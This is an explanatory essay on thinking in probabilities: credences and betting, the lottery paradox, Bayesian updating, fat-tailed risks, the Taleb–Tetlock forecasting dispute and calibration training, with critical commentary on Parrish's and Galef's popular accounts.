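# Thinking in probabilities: degrees of confidence in place of yes-or-no belief

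## What a degree of belief is, and whether it can replace yes-or-no belief

Thinking in probabilities is the habit of holding a belief as a degree of confidence between 0 and 100 percent and changing that figure as evidence arrives. It contrasts with yes-or-no belief, in which a person accepts a statement, rejects it or suspends judgment. The mathematics goes back to Blaise Pascal and Pierre de Fermat in the 1650s, and in 1926 the philosopher Frank Ramsey gave the first formal account of degrees of belief. More recently, writers have recommended the habit in books of practical advice.

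Two popular teachers of thinking in probabilities are Shane Parrish and Julia Galef. Parrish runs Farnam Street, a website and podcast about decision-making, and wrote *The Great Mental Models Volume 1* (2019, revised 2024) with Rhiannon Beaubien. Galef has a degree in statistics and co-founded the Center for Applied Rationality, a non-profit that trains people to make better decisions. She also hosted the podcast *Rationally Speaking* and wrote *The Scout Mindset* (2021), whose title contrasts a scout, who wants an accurate map, with a soldier, who defends a position. She was a guest on Parrish's podcast in *The Art of Changing Minds*.

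### Credence

Philosophers call a person's degree of confidence that a statement is true a credence, and they write it as a number from 0 to 1 or as a percentage. Galef prefers to talk of beliefs in "grayscale". In a podcast interview, You Are Not So Smart's *Transcript*, she gives the example of a job applicant waiting to hear back. The applicant becomes more confident when she learns that the employer wanted people with her degree, then less confident when she learns that an unusual number of people applied. Nobody finds this odd, but Galef complains that people stop adjusting their confidence when the belief is political or ideological. She says they may concede that they are less than certain which party is better, yet they never become more or less confident in response to news.

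Two people can have different credences about the same claim without either being wrong, because a credence depends on what a person knows. Galef gives the example of flipping a coin, looking at it and covering it with her hand. The coin has landed tails. If someone asks how probable heads is, a companion who hasn't seen the coin should say one half. Galef should say close to zero, but not exactly zero, because she might have misread the coin.

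A credence that a coin will land heads is different from an opinion about the coin's physical tendency to do so. The philosopher Lara Buchak illustrates the difference in *Belief, Credence, and Norms* with a coin weighted to land heads either 80 percent or 20 percent of the time, with no indication of which. A sensible person's credence in heads is 50 percent, even though she is sure that the coin's own chance of heads is not 50 percent.

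Many people object that a probability needs a frequency behind it. A die shows three on about one roll in six, and one can check this by rolling. Galef gives an example from before the 2016 election that can't be checked this way, which is whether inflation would rise under a President Hillary Clinton. Even ten Clinton terms would not repeat the experiment, since the world would have changed between them. Galef acknowledges that some philosophers refuse to speak of probability here, but she answers that one can read a credence from the odds a person would accept. Someone who would risk up to $2 to win $1 on rising inflation has a credence of two-thirds, because at that credence the expected gain (two-thirds of $1) equals the expected loss (one-third of $2).

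The Italian mathematician Bruno de Finetti defined your credence in an event as the price at which you would either buy or sell a bet that pays 1 if the event happens and nothing if it does not (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Interpretations of Probability*). In practice, the most people would pay for a bet is often lower than the least they would sell it for. In *Bayesian Mindset*, Holden Karnofsky imagines a ticket worth $100 if fully self-driving cars are on sale by 2030. He would not buy it for $80 or sell it for $20, so his credence lies between 20 and 80 percent, and he takes 50 percent as a starting point for further research.

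The betting reading also explains why credences should obey the rules of probability. Suppose a tennis match will take place in only one city, and a fan has a credence of 30 percent in Boston, 30 percent in New York and 50 percent in "Boston or New York", when the last figure should be 60. A bettor can sell her a $1 bet on each city for 30 cents apiece and buy from her a $1 bet on the pair for 50 cents. If she wins $1 on either city, she must pay out $1 on the pair, so she loses 10 cents wherever the match takes place. Philosophers call such a set of bets a Dutch book. Avoiding one is a fairly weak requirement, though. Strict followers of de Finetti ask only that credences obey the probability rules and change in the proper way with evidence, which allows some very strange opinions.

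Betting is known to be an imperfect measure of credence. People refuse bets because they dislike risk, take them because they enjoy gambling, or bluff. A dollar also matters more to a poor person than to a billionaire, so the same credence can produce different prices. The equivalent bet test removes some of this distortion by offering the same prize on both sides of a comparison. A bet cannot measure credence at all if the bettor could not use the winnings. During the solar eclipse of August 1999, for example, a man in Britain bet on the end of the world, with a million pounds to be paid if it happened. Bets on p(doom), a person's credence that AI will cause a catastrophe such as human extinction, have the same problem. A bet also cannot reveal a credence in a claim that nobody could ever verify, which makes the betting interpretation incomplete, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of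 Philosophy's *Notes to Interpretations of Probability*. A common repair is to ask which odds a person regards as fair, whether or not she would put money down. Betting is then a way of finding out a credence, and the credence itself is a state of confidence that a person may have without ever betting.

### The lottery paradox

The simplest way to connect credences with yes-or-no beliefs is to say that believing something means having a credence in it above some threshold. The rule for rational belief that follows from this is called the Lockean thesis, after some remarks of John Locke's. Paul Silva, in *The Lockean Thesis*, finds little agreement on where the threshold should be, except that it lies between one half and 1.

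Suppose the threshold for belief is 99 percent, and a fair lottery has 1,000 tickets and exactly one winner. The credence that ticket 1 will lose is 99.9 percent, which is above the threshold, so one believes that ticket 1 will lose. The same is true of every other ticket. If someone who believes two things may also believe both together, which is a natural assumption, then one may combine all 1,000 beliefs into the belief that every ticket will lose. But one also believes that some ticket will win, because the rules guarantee it.

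Henry Kyburg published this paradox in 1961. A stricter threshold for belief only moves the problem to larger lotteries. A threshold of 99.95 percent avoids the paradox with 1,000 tickets but not with 2,000. Credences show where the reasoning goes wrong. In the 1,000-ticket lottery, the probability that the first ten tickets all lose is exactly 99 percent. Adding the eleventh lowers it to 98.9 percent, below the 99 percent threshold, and by the five-hundredth it is 50 percent. Each added belief lowers the probability that all of them are true, and a list of yes-or-no beliefs doesn't show this decline.

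Some philosophers avoid the lottery problem by giving up the threshold and counting only a credence of exactly 1 as belief, since no one should be that sure that a given ticket will lose. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Formal Representations of Belief* gives two objections. Someone with a credence of 1 that Millard Fillmore was the thirteenth US president ought to accept a bet that wins her a dollar if she is right and costs her a million if she is wrong. She could also never change her mind, because the standard rule for updating cannot lower a credence of 1.

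Hannes Leitgeb's subtler proposal is that a belief needs a credence that stays high whatever one might learn, as long as the new information is compatible with what one already believes. Lottery beliefs fail this test, because one's credence that ticket 1 will lose falls to one half on learning that the winner is either ticket 1 or ticket 2. But many sound beliefs fail it too. For example, a doctor might give a patient a probability of one half of surviving exactly one month, one quarter of surviving exactly two, and so on, halving each time. She would be more than 99.9 percent confident that he will die within the year, but under Leitgeb's rule she would not be permitted to believe it.

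Kyburg gave up the principle that someone who believes each of several claims should also believe them all together. On his view, a person can believe of each lottery ticket that it will lose without believing that they all will. Silva explains the appeal of this view by calculating that twelve independent claims, each 90 percent probable, have only about a 28 percent chance of all being true. Giving up the principle also lets an author stand by every sentence in her book and still expect the book to contain a mistake somewhere. The drawback is that a person could accept every premise of a valid argument without accepting the conclusion, and if there are many premises she might be right to do so.

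Richard Jeffrey (1970), in *Dracula Meets Wolfman*, proposed giving up yes-or-no belief. In the lottery, a person has a credence of 0.999 that each ticket will lose and a credence of 1 that one of them will win. These credences are consistent, and on Jeffrey's view they fully describe what she believes. He wrote that Ramsey had "sucked the marrow out of the ordinary notion" of belief, and he invited anyone who thought something valuable remained to show it to him. Of these solutions to the lottery paradox, only Jeffrey's replaces yes-or-no belief with degrees of confidence.

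Some philosophers would rather give up credences than yes-or-no belief. Gilbert Harman argued that people have very few explicit degrees of belief, and that a "strong" belief is just a yes-or-no belief that would be hard to give up. Julia Staffel replies with the example of a jar of red and black marbles. After 20 draws, 19 of them black, someone might be 95 percent confident that the last of two million draws will be black. After a million draws, 900,000 of them black, they would be only 90 percent confident, but that opinion would be much harder to change. How confident someone is therefore differs from how hard their opinion is to change. The example also shows a limitation of credences, because someone told only the figure of 95 percent would not know that it rests on 20 draws.

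### What yes-or-no belief is still good for

Buchak responds to Jeffrey's invitation with two examples of traffic accidents. In the first, a blue bus hits a woman's car at night, and she can prove only that the Blue Bus Company runs 80 percent of the blue buses in the city. In the second, the bus is green, two companies run equal numbers of green buses, and an eyewitness who is right 75 percent of the time identifies the Green Bus Company. A civil court needs only to find the claim more likely than not. Most courts would still reject the first claim because it rests only on statistics, but the second could succeed even though it is less probable.

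She thinks ordinary belief works the same way. Suppose someone stole your phone, and only Jake and Barbara were in the room. If men were ten times as likely as women to steal phones, your credence that Jake did it should be 10 in 11, or about 91 percent. Jake could still fairly object that you have no evidence about him in particular. If men and women were equally likely to steal phones, but a 90 percent reliable witness reported seeing Jake take yours, you could reasonably believe him guilty, even though your credence would be slightly lower. People also don't assign blame in proportion to credence, which would mean blaming Jake at 91 percent strength and Barbara at 9 percent.

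A defender of credences alone could try to explain the difference by saying that credences based on statistics are more fragile, but Buchak's example counts against this. She adds a new witness, 75 percent reliable, who names the other company. Confidence in the blue bus falls from 80 to 57 percent, and in the green bus from 75 to 50, so the statistical credence holds up at least as well. A better reply is about causes. Guilt can cause a guilty look, but it cannot cause Jake to be a man. The defender might try to express this using credences about what would have happened had Jake been innocent, but Buchak doubts that a reasonable person needs such credences. The bluntest reply is that we should change our practices of blame.

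Nobody has fully explained the intuition. In *Statistical resentment*, Enoch and Spectre hold that even if 95 percent of your co-workers badmouth each other, that statistic can never make it appropriate to resent a particular colleague, but they admit they have no fully general explanation of why. Buchak claims only that statistics fall short in some cases, and she agrees that you should bet on Jake if only money were at stake. So her cases count against using credences alone to decide whom to accuse, but not against using them to make predictions and bets.

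A more practical reason for keeping yes-or-no belief is that credences take a lot of work. Ten yes-or-no questions, none of which settles any other, have 1,024 possible sets of answers, and a complete set of credences has to cover them all. Twenty questions have over a million. If the answers have no bearing on one another, ten credences are enough for ten questions, but the questions people care about are usually connected.

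Staffel, in *How Do Beliefs Simplify Reasoning?*, illustrates how belief makes reasoning easier. You want to know whether rain will interrupt a tennis match, but you have forgotten which city it is in. You give New York and Boston 48 percent each and Los Angeles 4 percent, and you put the chance of rain at 70, 90 and 10 percent respectively. The full calculation weights each city's chance of rain by your credence that the match is there, and comes to 77.2 percent. If you simply believe that the match is not in Los Angeles, you can average 70 and 90 to get 80 percent, which is less than three points off.

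Such beliefs can be temporary. You might take it for granted that your bus gets in at six until a friend says it would be a disaster if you were late. Then you start thinking about delays. Staffel points out that recalculating every credence each time one rules a possibility in or out would take as much effort as the shortcut saves. She concludes that people use cruder methods and are somewhat inconsistent as a result.

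### Which beliefs deserve a number

Galef's practice is closer to Staffel's picture than to Jeffrey's. She told *You Are Not So Smart* that she probably has millions of beliefs, counting ones such as whether a colleague is in the office or whether lunch will be Indian or Thai, and that she leaves the vast majority of them alone because updating everything connected with each new fact would be paralyzing. She goes back to a belief when a decision depends on it or when someone disagrees with her, and she thinks the habit matters most for medium-sized and large decisions. She told the physicist Sean Carroll, in *Julia Galef on Openness, Bias, and Rationality*, that a scout need not look at the map all the time, and that a person can honestly decline to look into a fringe claim because it is too improbable to be worth the time. Karnofsky likewise reserves the full method for important decisions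 with a fairly clear goal and thinks it would not help with most others.

This concession answers the objection about finite minds, but it means that degrees of confidence supplement yes-or-no belief rather than replace it. Galef teaches a second way of holding a belief, for use when the stakes justify the effort.

Galef warns that people who have learned that few things are certain can start treating all uncertain things as equally uncertain, a mistake that the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky named the "fallacy of gray". She hears it most often as an excuse, when the evidence strongly favors a conclusion that the listener dislikes and the listener replies that we just can't know. That reply is still yes-or-no thinking with "suspend judgment" added as a third option, even if it sounds modest. Credences of 95 percent and 55 percent both fall short of certainty, but a ticket that pays $100 if the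 claim is true is worth $95 at the first and $55 at the second. Her remedy is to ask honestly how likely the evidence would be if the claim were true, and how likely if it were false, which is the comparison that Bayes' rule relies on.

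## Bayes' rule, fat tails and one-sided errors

Parrish's chapter on probability covers Bayesian updating, fat-tailed curves and asymmetries. All three ideas are sound, but the chapter explains some of them loosely. Farnam Street's *The Value of Probabilistic Thinking* is the online version, published as a sample chapter of his book. The wording in print may differ, since the publisher's page, Farnam Street's *The Great Mental Models*, advertises "materially revised content" in the newer editions.

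### Updating on evidence

Bayes' rule tells a person how far to change a credence when evidence arrives. It takes its name from Thomas Bayes, an English minister whose essay on the problem reached the Royal Society in 1763, two years after his death. The rule is simplest in terms of odds. A credence of 20 percent means odds of 1 to 4, because the statement has one chance of being true for every four of being false. Then:

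odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × likelihood ratio

The prior is the credence before the evidence. The likelihood ratio is how probable the evidence is if the statement is true, divided by how probable it is if the statement is false. Galef's simplest example is a new haircut. Most people will say it looks good whether or not they like it, so their compliments have a ratio close to 1 and should barely change the credence. A blunt friend would rarely say so unless she meant it, so her compliment has a high ratio.

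In Galef's main example, from her interview with *You Are Not So Smart*, a woman tests positive for breast cancer on a screening test. Suppose that one woman in 1,000 has the disease and that the test is right 90 percent of the time, both for women who have it and for women who don't. The probability that she has cancer is then about 0.9 percent. The prior odds are 1 to 999. A positive result is 90 percent probable if she is ill and 10 percent if she is healthy, so the likelihood ratio is 9 and the new odds are 9 to 999. Many doctors get this question wrong. Some people answer 90 percent, and doctors who remember that the disease is rare may still say 70 or 80.

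Counting people gives the same answer. Out of 10,000 women, 10 have cancer, and 9 of them test positive. Of the 9,990 who don't have it, 999 also test positive, so only 9 of the 1,008 positive results are correct. A second positive test would raise the probability of cancer to 7.5 percent and a third to 42 percent, if the tests' errors are independent. If something harmless in the woman's tissue set off the first test, it would probably set off the next one too, and repeating the test would give her doctor much less information.

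The prior in this example comes from a base rate, which is how often something happens in a relevant group. A prior can differ from a base rate, though Galef treats the terms as synonyms. A woman with a strong family history of breast cancer should start with a prior above 1 in 1,000, the base rate among all women.

Galef and some colleagues were renting a house when a plumber looked into rooms that were clearly not the kitchen or bathroom. They had heard of plumbers who scout houses for burglars, and they wondered whether to leave. They looked up the base rate of burglaries in the area, asked how much more probable the snooping would be if a burglary was coming, and decided that they shouldn't be very worried. Galef gives no figures, so suppose that the chance of a burglary on a given night was 1 in 5,000 and that the snooping was ten times as probable before a burglary as otherwise. The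 odds of a burglary would then rise from 1:4,999 to 10:4,999, which is a probability of about 0.2 percent. For a burglary to be as likely as not, the snooping would have to be about 5,000 times as probable before a burglary as otherwise.

People make a different mistake when they dismiss evidence because they can explain it. After a minor car crash, a driver will often look for a plausible story in which she wasn't at fault, and if she finds one, she keeps the same opinion of her driving. Galef agrees that the story is often true. But the driver can't be sure of it, and bad drivers crash more often than good ones. Suppose she was 80 percent confident that she was a good driver, and that bad drivers are twice as likely to have such a crash (again, invented figures). Her odds of being a good driver should fall from 4:1 to 2:1, which lowers her confidence to 67 percent. A good excuse brings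 the likelihood ratio closer to 1, but it cancels the evidence completely only if she is certain that any driver would have crashed.

Evidence can also fit a belief perfectly but barely support it. When a colleague whom Galef calls Bob complained that another colleague had been late to meetings, she took it as proof that Bob was jealous. Later she realized that Bob dislikes lateness and complains a lot, so he would probably have complained even if he weren't jealous. But weak evidence adds up. Ten independent pieces of evidence, each with a likelihood ratio of only 1.2, have a combined ratio of about 6, which is enough to raise a credence from 50 to 86 percent, while someone who dismisses each piece as too weak to matter will stay at 50.

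Parrish's example of Bayesian thinking is a headline about rising stabbings. The reader's chance of being a victim was 1 in 10,000 last year and has doubled to 2 in 10,000. Parrish concludes that the reader is still quite safe, since twice a very small risk is still very small. This is a useful point but not a Bayesian update, because the reader accepts the new figure and uses the old one only for comparison. The contrasting example, the rise in diagnosed diabetes from 0.93 percent of Americans in 1958 to 7.4 percent in 2015, is also a comparison of levels and trends.

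A Bayesian would ask whether the danger had really doubled or the town had just had an unlucky year. In a town of 10,000 people, the old rate means an average of one stabbing a year and the doubled rate means two. If stabbings happen independently and the town has two, the likelihood ratio in favor of a real doubling is only about 1.5. In a city of 100,000 with 20 stabbings instead of the usual 10, the ratio is about 48. The Bayesian would then multiply this ratio by the prior odds of a sudden doubling, which are low if crime has been falling for decades.

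The chapter also misuses the term "likelihood ratio", applying it to a warning not to let priors get in the way of new knowledge. The warning is good advice, but a likelihood ratio is a number, such as the 9 in the screening test. Without that number, a reader knows that evidence should change her mind but not by how much.

### Fat tails

Priors often come from past records, and Parrish's second idea concerns cases in which those records mislead. Human height follows a bell curve, with most people near the average and few far from it. Parrish writes that you will never meet a man ten times the average size, but you may well meet people who are ten, 100 or 10,000 times richer than average. Wealth has a fat tail, meaning that extreme values are common or large enough to dominate the average. *The Precautionary Principle (with Application to the Genetic Modification of Organisms)* (2014) notes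 that no human being weighs as much as ten average adults, but one person can be richer than the poorest two billion.

As values become more extreme, their probabilities fall faster on a bell curve than on a fat-tailed curve. The chapter instead says the difference is that a fat-tailed curve has "no real cap" on extreme events, but mathematically a bell curve has no cap either. On a bell curve, values more than four standard deviations (the usual measure of spread) above the average are about 700 times rarer than values more than two above it. Values more than eight above it are about 50 billion times rarer than values more than four above it.

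In a fat tail, each doubling in size divides the probability of exceeding that size by roughly the same factor. Much of the work on this subject is by Nassim Nicholas Taleb, a former options trader whose book *Antifragile* Parrish cites. *On Single Point Forecasts for Fat-Tailed Variables* (Taleb, Bar-Yam and Cirillo, 2020) defines a fat tail as one in which the probability of exceeding a large value x is roughly proportional to x^−α, so a smaller α means a fatter tail. If 20 percent of people own 80 percent of the land, α is about 1.16, and each doubling divides the probability by only about 2.2.

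Fat tails often come from processes that multiply. Cirillo and Taleb (2020), in *Tail Risk of Contagious Diseases*, therefore reject comparisons between deaths from epidemics and deaths from car accidents or falls from ladders, since one infection can cause several more, whereas one fall doesn't cause another. When cases multiply, small differences in the growth rate lead to very large differences in the total. If nothing slows it down, an outbreak that starts with one case and grows by 10 percent a day reaches about 14,000 cases after 100 days, while one that grows by 12 percent a day reaches about 84,000.

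Parrish applies the idea to a country where 1,000 people died last year from slipping on the stairs and 500 died from terrorism. He argues that deaths on stairs behave like height and deaths from terrorism behave like wealth, so one year's totals may not show which is more dangerous. As an invented example, suppose stairs kill 1,000 people every year, while terrorism has a 1 percent chance each year of killing 100,000 and otherwise kills 500. Terrorism then averages 0.99 × 500 + 0.01 × 100,000 = 1,495 deaths a year, well above the figure for stairs. Yet a ten-year record has about a 90 percent chance of containing no extreme year and showing an average of 500. A ten-year record with one extreme year shows an average of 10,450, which is far too high. You would need about 300 years of records for a 95 percent chance of seeing at least one extreme year.

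Even with a fat tail, terrorism is the greater danger only if extreme years are likely enough. If the chance of an extreme year were 0.1 percent, terrorism would kill about 600 people a year on average, fewer than stairs do. Ten years without an extreme year are 99 percent probable if the yearly chance is 0.1 percent and 90 percent probable if it is 1 percent. The likelihood ratio is only 1.1, so the record is almost no help in deciding which figure is right.

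Real fat tails are harder to deal with than this example because nobody knows how large the worst case is. Taleb and colleagues report that it takes about 100 trillion observations from an 80/20 distribution to get an average as reliable as one from 30 observations of a bell curve. When α is 1 or less, as they estimate it is for deaths in pandemics, the theoretical average is infinite. The true average must be finite, because deaths can't exceed the world's population, but past deaths are still a very poor guide to it. Taleb and colleagues therefore recommend planning for extremes, as the Dutch do when they build dykes for the highest seas they can expect. Parrish similarly advises arranging things so as to survive, or even benefit from, events that nobody can predict.

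### How probable and how bad

The probability of an event is separate from the size of the loss it would cause. Taleb (2019), in *On the Statistical Differences between Binary Forecasts and Real World Payoffs*, tells of a trader who told his manager that the market would go up. The manager was angry to discover that the trader had bet on a fall, but the forecast and the bet were consistent. Suppose the market has a 90 percent chance of rising by 1 percent and a 10 percent chance of falling by 20 percent. A rise is much more likely, but the average result is a fall of 1.1 percent, so a bet on a fall makes money on average.

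People often estimate an expected loss by multiplying the probability of passing some threshold by the loss at the threshold. This gives too low a figure, because losses past the threshold can be larger. For example, a 1 percent chance of a disaster that kills at least 1,000 people means 10 expected deaths only if every such disaster kills exactly 1,000. On a bell curve the error is small, about 14 percent for a threshold with a 1 percent chance of being passed. In a fat tail, the correct figure is α/(α − 1) times as large. With an α of 1.16 that factor is 7.25, so the expected number of deaths is about 73. A forecaster could know exactly how often disasters pass the threshold and still be badly wrong about how many people they will kill.

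Taleb thinks words such as "collapse" and "disaster" hide this problem. He compares a yes-or-no bet on a collapse to health insurance that pays a fixed sum to anyone who is "very ill", whatever the illness. In 2007 the bank Morgan Stanley tried to protect itself against a "collapse" in real estate without realizing that a collapse could come in many sizes, some worse than it expected.

The psychologist Philip Tetlock runs forecasting tournaments that score people on yes-or-no questions, and he calls those with the best records superforecasters. Taleb and Tetlock (2013) warned in *On the Difference between Binary Prediction and True Exposure* that using yes-or-no bets to protect against open-ended losses "can be disastrous". They later disagreed about what this means for tournaments, and in 2020 Taleb, Bar-Yam and Cirillo called superforecasting a "masquerade" when it came to extreme risks.

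Tetlock, Lu and Mellers (2022), in *False Dichotomy Alert*, reply that the tournaments were never meant to measure such risks. The questions covered events with a probability of roughly 10 to 90 percent whose outcomes would soon be known. They argue that skill on these questions is still useful because small events can give early warning of large ones, and because better forecasters raise fewer false alarms. In their rough illustration, superforecasters who catch half of the real threats also raise the alarm in 16 percent of harmless cases, compared with 31 percent for ordinary forecasters. Policymakers then decide how many false alarms to tolerate.

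They also argue that precaution depends on probabilities. People can tell a story of catastrophe about almost any technology, from genetically modified crops to the Large Hadron Collider, and anyone who dismisses some of these stories is judging them improbable. But they concede that forecasting skill probably fades toward zero as events become rarer, and that nobody knows how quickly.

Taleb, Richman and colleagues (2023) answer in *The Probability Conflation* that skill at predicting a probability "provides no information" about the expected loss. They ask whether refining the chance of a conflict in the South China Sea from 15 to 17 percent would change any practical decision. The claim about information is too strong, because the expected loss from disasters above a threshold is their probability times their average size. If the average size stays the same, ten times the probability means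 ten times the expected loss. But Taleb and his colleagues are right that the average size can also change, sometimes in the opposite direction, and that a good tournament score doesn't show that a forecaster can estimate it. In the case of stairs and terrorism, Tetlock could say that the comparison depends on whether the chance of an extreme year is 0.1 or 1 percent. Taleb could answer that a good record of forecasting ordinary years would not show which figure is right.

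### Doubt, bias and unequal stakes

Parrish begins his third part with "metaprobability", the probability that your probability estimates are any good. He says it "has to do with asymmetries" and gives examples of people who are too optimistic. But doubting an estimate, making errors mostly in one direction, and facing unequal gains and losses are three different things.

Doubt about an estimate need not be a reason to raise or lower it, but it does affect how readily one should change it in response to new evidence. Buchak's coin is weighted to land heads either 80 or 20 percent of the time, and one doesn't know which. Both that coin and a fair coin deserve a credence of 50 percent in heads. If the first toss lands heads, the credence in heads on the next toss should rise to 68 percent for Buchak's coin but stay at 50 percent for the fair one.

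Uncertainty about how fat a tail is is an exception, because it raises the expected loss. If α is equally likely to be 1.2 or 2, the factor α/(α − 1) is either 6 or 2, which averages 4. If α were known to be 1.6, the midpoint, the factor would be only 2.7.

Parrish illustrates one-sided errors with investors and drivers. Professional investors pitch ideas they say will return 20 to 40 percent a year, but very few achieve this, and the US stock market has returned no more than 7 or 8 percent a year over a long period. Drivers who leave "on time" often arrive 20 percent late and almost never 20 percent early. Someone whose estimates are consistently too low can correct them by adding the usual shortfall.

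But frequent lateness doesn't always mean an estimate was biased. Suppose a drive takes 30 minutes on seven days out of ten and 45 minutes on the other three. Someone who says it usually takes 30 minutes is right, yet she will never be early and will often be late. She would be wrong to plan as if 30 minutes were the average, which is 34.5 minutes. An investor's pitch is also a sales document, so the promised return may be higher than the investor privately expects.

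Unequal gains and losses matter to a decision even when the probability estimate is perfect. Suppose that leaving for the airport half an hour earlier costs a traveler $15 worth of her time and cuts her chance of missing a $400 flight from 10 percent to 2 percent. The lower risk saves her $32 on average, which is $17 more than her time is worth, so she should leave early. She doesn't need to believe that she would probably miss the flight otherwise. Similarly, a venture capitalist can sensibly back a company that will probably fail, if success would pay enough.

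### The case of Vera Atkins

Parrish's last example is Vera Atkins, an intelligence officer in the French section of Britain's Special Operations Executive, which sent agents into occupied France during the Second World War. By Parrish's count, she sent 400 agents, and 100 of them "were captured and killed". Parrish takes these numbers as a sign of asymmetry in the estimates of each agent's chance of success.

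We can't judge Atkins's estimates from the number of deaths without knowing what the estimates were. If she gave each agent a 75 percent chance of surviving, she expected 100 deaths out of 400, which is what happened. If she gave them 95 percent, she expected 20 deaths and was much too optimistic. If she gave them 50 percent, she expected 200 and was too pessimistic. The chapter reports no forecasts by Atkins. It also counts deaths as failures, although an agent could complete valuable sabotage before the Germans caught her. Atkins might have knowingly accepted a high risk of death because she thought the possible gain from a mission outweighed the possible loss.

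According to WW2 Today's *Secret War*, the records are too sparse to establish exactly how many agents went to France or how many the Germans captured. Atkins also did not choose the agents alone. M. R. D. Foot's official history, *SOE in France 1940–44*, names Selwyn Jepson as the section's recruiting officer in 1942 and 1943. It describes the arrangements for testing and accepting agents as "not systematic at all", which is hard to reconcile with Parrish's picture of continually updated estimates.

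One mistake in London could lead to many deaths, so the 400 deaths were not separate tests of judgment either. In 1943 a message arrived from the radio of an agent named Gilbert Norman without his true security check, which was meant to show that he was free. Maurice Buckmaster, the head of the section, replied with a reminder to include it. A careless agent might have forgotten the check, but its absence was far more probable if the Germans had captured him, as they had. Like the driver after a minor crash, Buckmaster had an innocent explanation, and he disregarded the evidence because of it. The section went on sending agents to networks that the Germans had penetrated, and the Germans arrested 27 of them on landing and later killed them.

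## Calibration: how to put a number on confidence and check it

Someone who writes down her credences can check them as a group. She can't check them one at a time, because even well-judged claims held at 75 percent should turn out false about a quarter of the time. She is calibrated if about 75 percent of the claims she holds at 75 percent prove true, and likewise at every other level. Weather forecasters, expert bridge players and racetrack bettors are all well calibrated, and they all find out quickly and often whether they were right.

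### Galef's quiz

Galef published forty questions to accompany her book, each with two possible answers. Some are true-or-false statements about animals or science. Others ask which of two countries had more people in 2019, or which of two historical figures, such as Saddam Hussein and Marilyn Monroe, was born first. The reader circles an answer and then circles how sure she is: 55, 65, 75, 85 or 95 percent. No options below 50 are needed, because someone who thinks her answer is probably wrong should switch to the other one.

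She then works out what share of her answers she got right at each confidence level. If she was right on six of the ten questions she marked 55 percent, her score at that level is 60 percent, which is close. If she was right on only 60 percent of the answers she marked 85 percent, she is overconfident.

Forty questions are too few for a reliable result at each confidence level. The standard deviation of a calibrated person's score is √(p(1 − p)/n), where p is the confidence level and n is the number of answers at that level. For eight answers at 75 percent, that is √(0.75 × 0.25/8), or about 15 percentage points. A calibrated person should expect six right answers, but about one time in nine will get four or fewer and look badly overconfident. An overconfident person who is right only 60 percent of the time at this level has a 32 percent chance of getting at least six right and looking calibrated.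 Reducing the standard deviation to 5 points would take 75 answers at that level.

Adding the levels together helps. If a reader spreads her forty answers evenly over the five levels, her average confidence is 75 percent, and she should get about 30 right, with a standard deviation of 2.6. A total of 22 would be strong evidence of overconfidence. A good total, however, can hide overconfidence at one level and underconfidence at another. A longer record is better still. *Takeaways from calibration training* reports 63 answers given at 80 percent confidence, of which 75 percent were right, a shortfall that chance could easily explain. In *Efforts to improve the accuracy of our judgments*, the grant-maker Open Philanthropy describes a larger training game that it developed for its staff and released to the public.

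### The equivalent bet test

Outside a quiz, people have to put their own number on their confidence. Galef recommends the equivalent bet test, which she adapted from Douglas Hubbard, who sells training in estimation. Suppose a homeowner wonders whether her builder will finish the kitchen by June 1. She imagines that she can try to win $1,000 either by betting that the builder will finish on time or by drawing a black marble from a jar of 100 marbles.

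With 50 black marbles in the jar, she would rather bet on the builder, so her credence is above 50 percent. With 80, she would rather bet on drawing a black one, so her credence is below 80 percent. At 70 she still prefers the jar, and at 60 she can't choose, so her credence is about 60 percent.

She has learned nothing about the builder from the test. It turned a vague feeling into a number, but the number rests on no more evidence than the feeling did. If she learned that he had finished only two of his last ten jobs on time, she should lower her credence considerably, and repeating the test would then give a lower figure. But the test would not have prompted her to ask about those jobs. At most, imagining money at stake may turn her attention from what she hopes will happen to what she expects.

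### The Brier score

The Brier score measures accuracy as the average squared gap between each forecast and its outcome, where an event counts as 1 if it happens and 0 if it doesn't. If a forecaster gives rain an 80 percent chance and it rains, that forecast scores (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04. If she also gives her train a 60 percent chance of being late and it arrives on time, that forecast scores (0.6 − 0)² = 0.36. Her Brier score is the average, 0.20. A perfect score is 0, and someone who always says 50 percent gets 0.25.

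A forecaster gets the best expected Brier score, which is the lowest, by reporting her actual credence. If her credence is 70 percent, her expected score is 0.21 if she reports 70 percent, 0.25 if she reports 50 percent, and 0.30 if she reports 100 percent.

It also exposes a weakness of calibration as a goal. Take 100 yes-or-no questions, half of which turn out yes. A forecaster who answers 50 percent every time is perfectly calibrated and tells nobody anything. Another forecaster says 90 percent on half of the questions and 10 percent on the rest, and the favored answer is correct nine times out of ten. She is also perfectly calibrated, but her Brier score is 0.09 instead of 0.25. What she has in addition is resolution, the ability to separate events that will happen from events that won't. The Brier score combines the two:

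Brier score = variability + calibration error − resolution

Variability depends only on how often the events happen, and here it is 0.25. Both forecasters have a calibration error of zero, but the first has a resolution of zero and the second has a resolution of 0.16. Similarly, a person could choose each of Galef's forty answers by coin toss, mark them all 55 percent, and appear well calibrated.

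### Whether a couple of hours is enough

Galef writes that a couple of hours of practice makes most people very well calibrated within a single domain, such as trivia, and that the skill carries over only partially to others. Good evidence supports the second claim. In *Training for calibration*, Lichtenstein and Fischhoff (1980) gave people 11 sessions of 200 questions each, with detailed feedback after every session. The trainees' calibration improved considerably, almost entirely after the first round of feedback. A second experiment with only three sessions had the same result. The training carried over modestly to several related tasks and not at all to two others. The experiments were small, with 24 trainees in all.

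Because people learned so fast, they may have picked up a simple correction, such as "take ten points off", rather than a better sense of which answers they knew. That correction would make their confidence ratings less accurate on questions where they were not overconfident.

This seems to have happened to 70 Canadian intelligence analysts. In *The effect of calibration training on the calibration of intelligence analysts' judgments*, Kelly and Mandel (2024) tested them before and after a commercial course from Hubbard's company. The course takes three to four hours and includes repeated quizzes, feedback and the equivalent bet test. For some questions, the analysts gave a range they were 90 percent sure contained a city's population. Their ranges were too narrow before the course and better afterwards. For others, which were two-choice like Galef's, they picked the larger of two cities.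 On these they were underconfident before the course and more so after it. Analysts who improved on one kind of question were no more likely to improve on the other, and Kelly and Mandel conclude that the course had mostly made people less confident in general.

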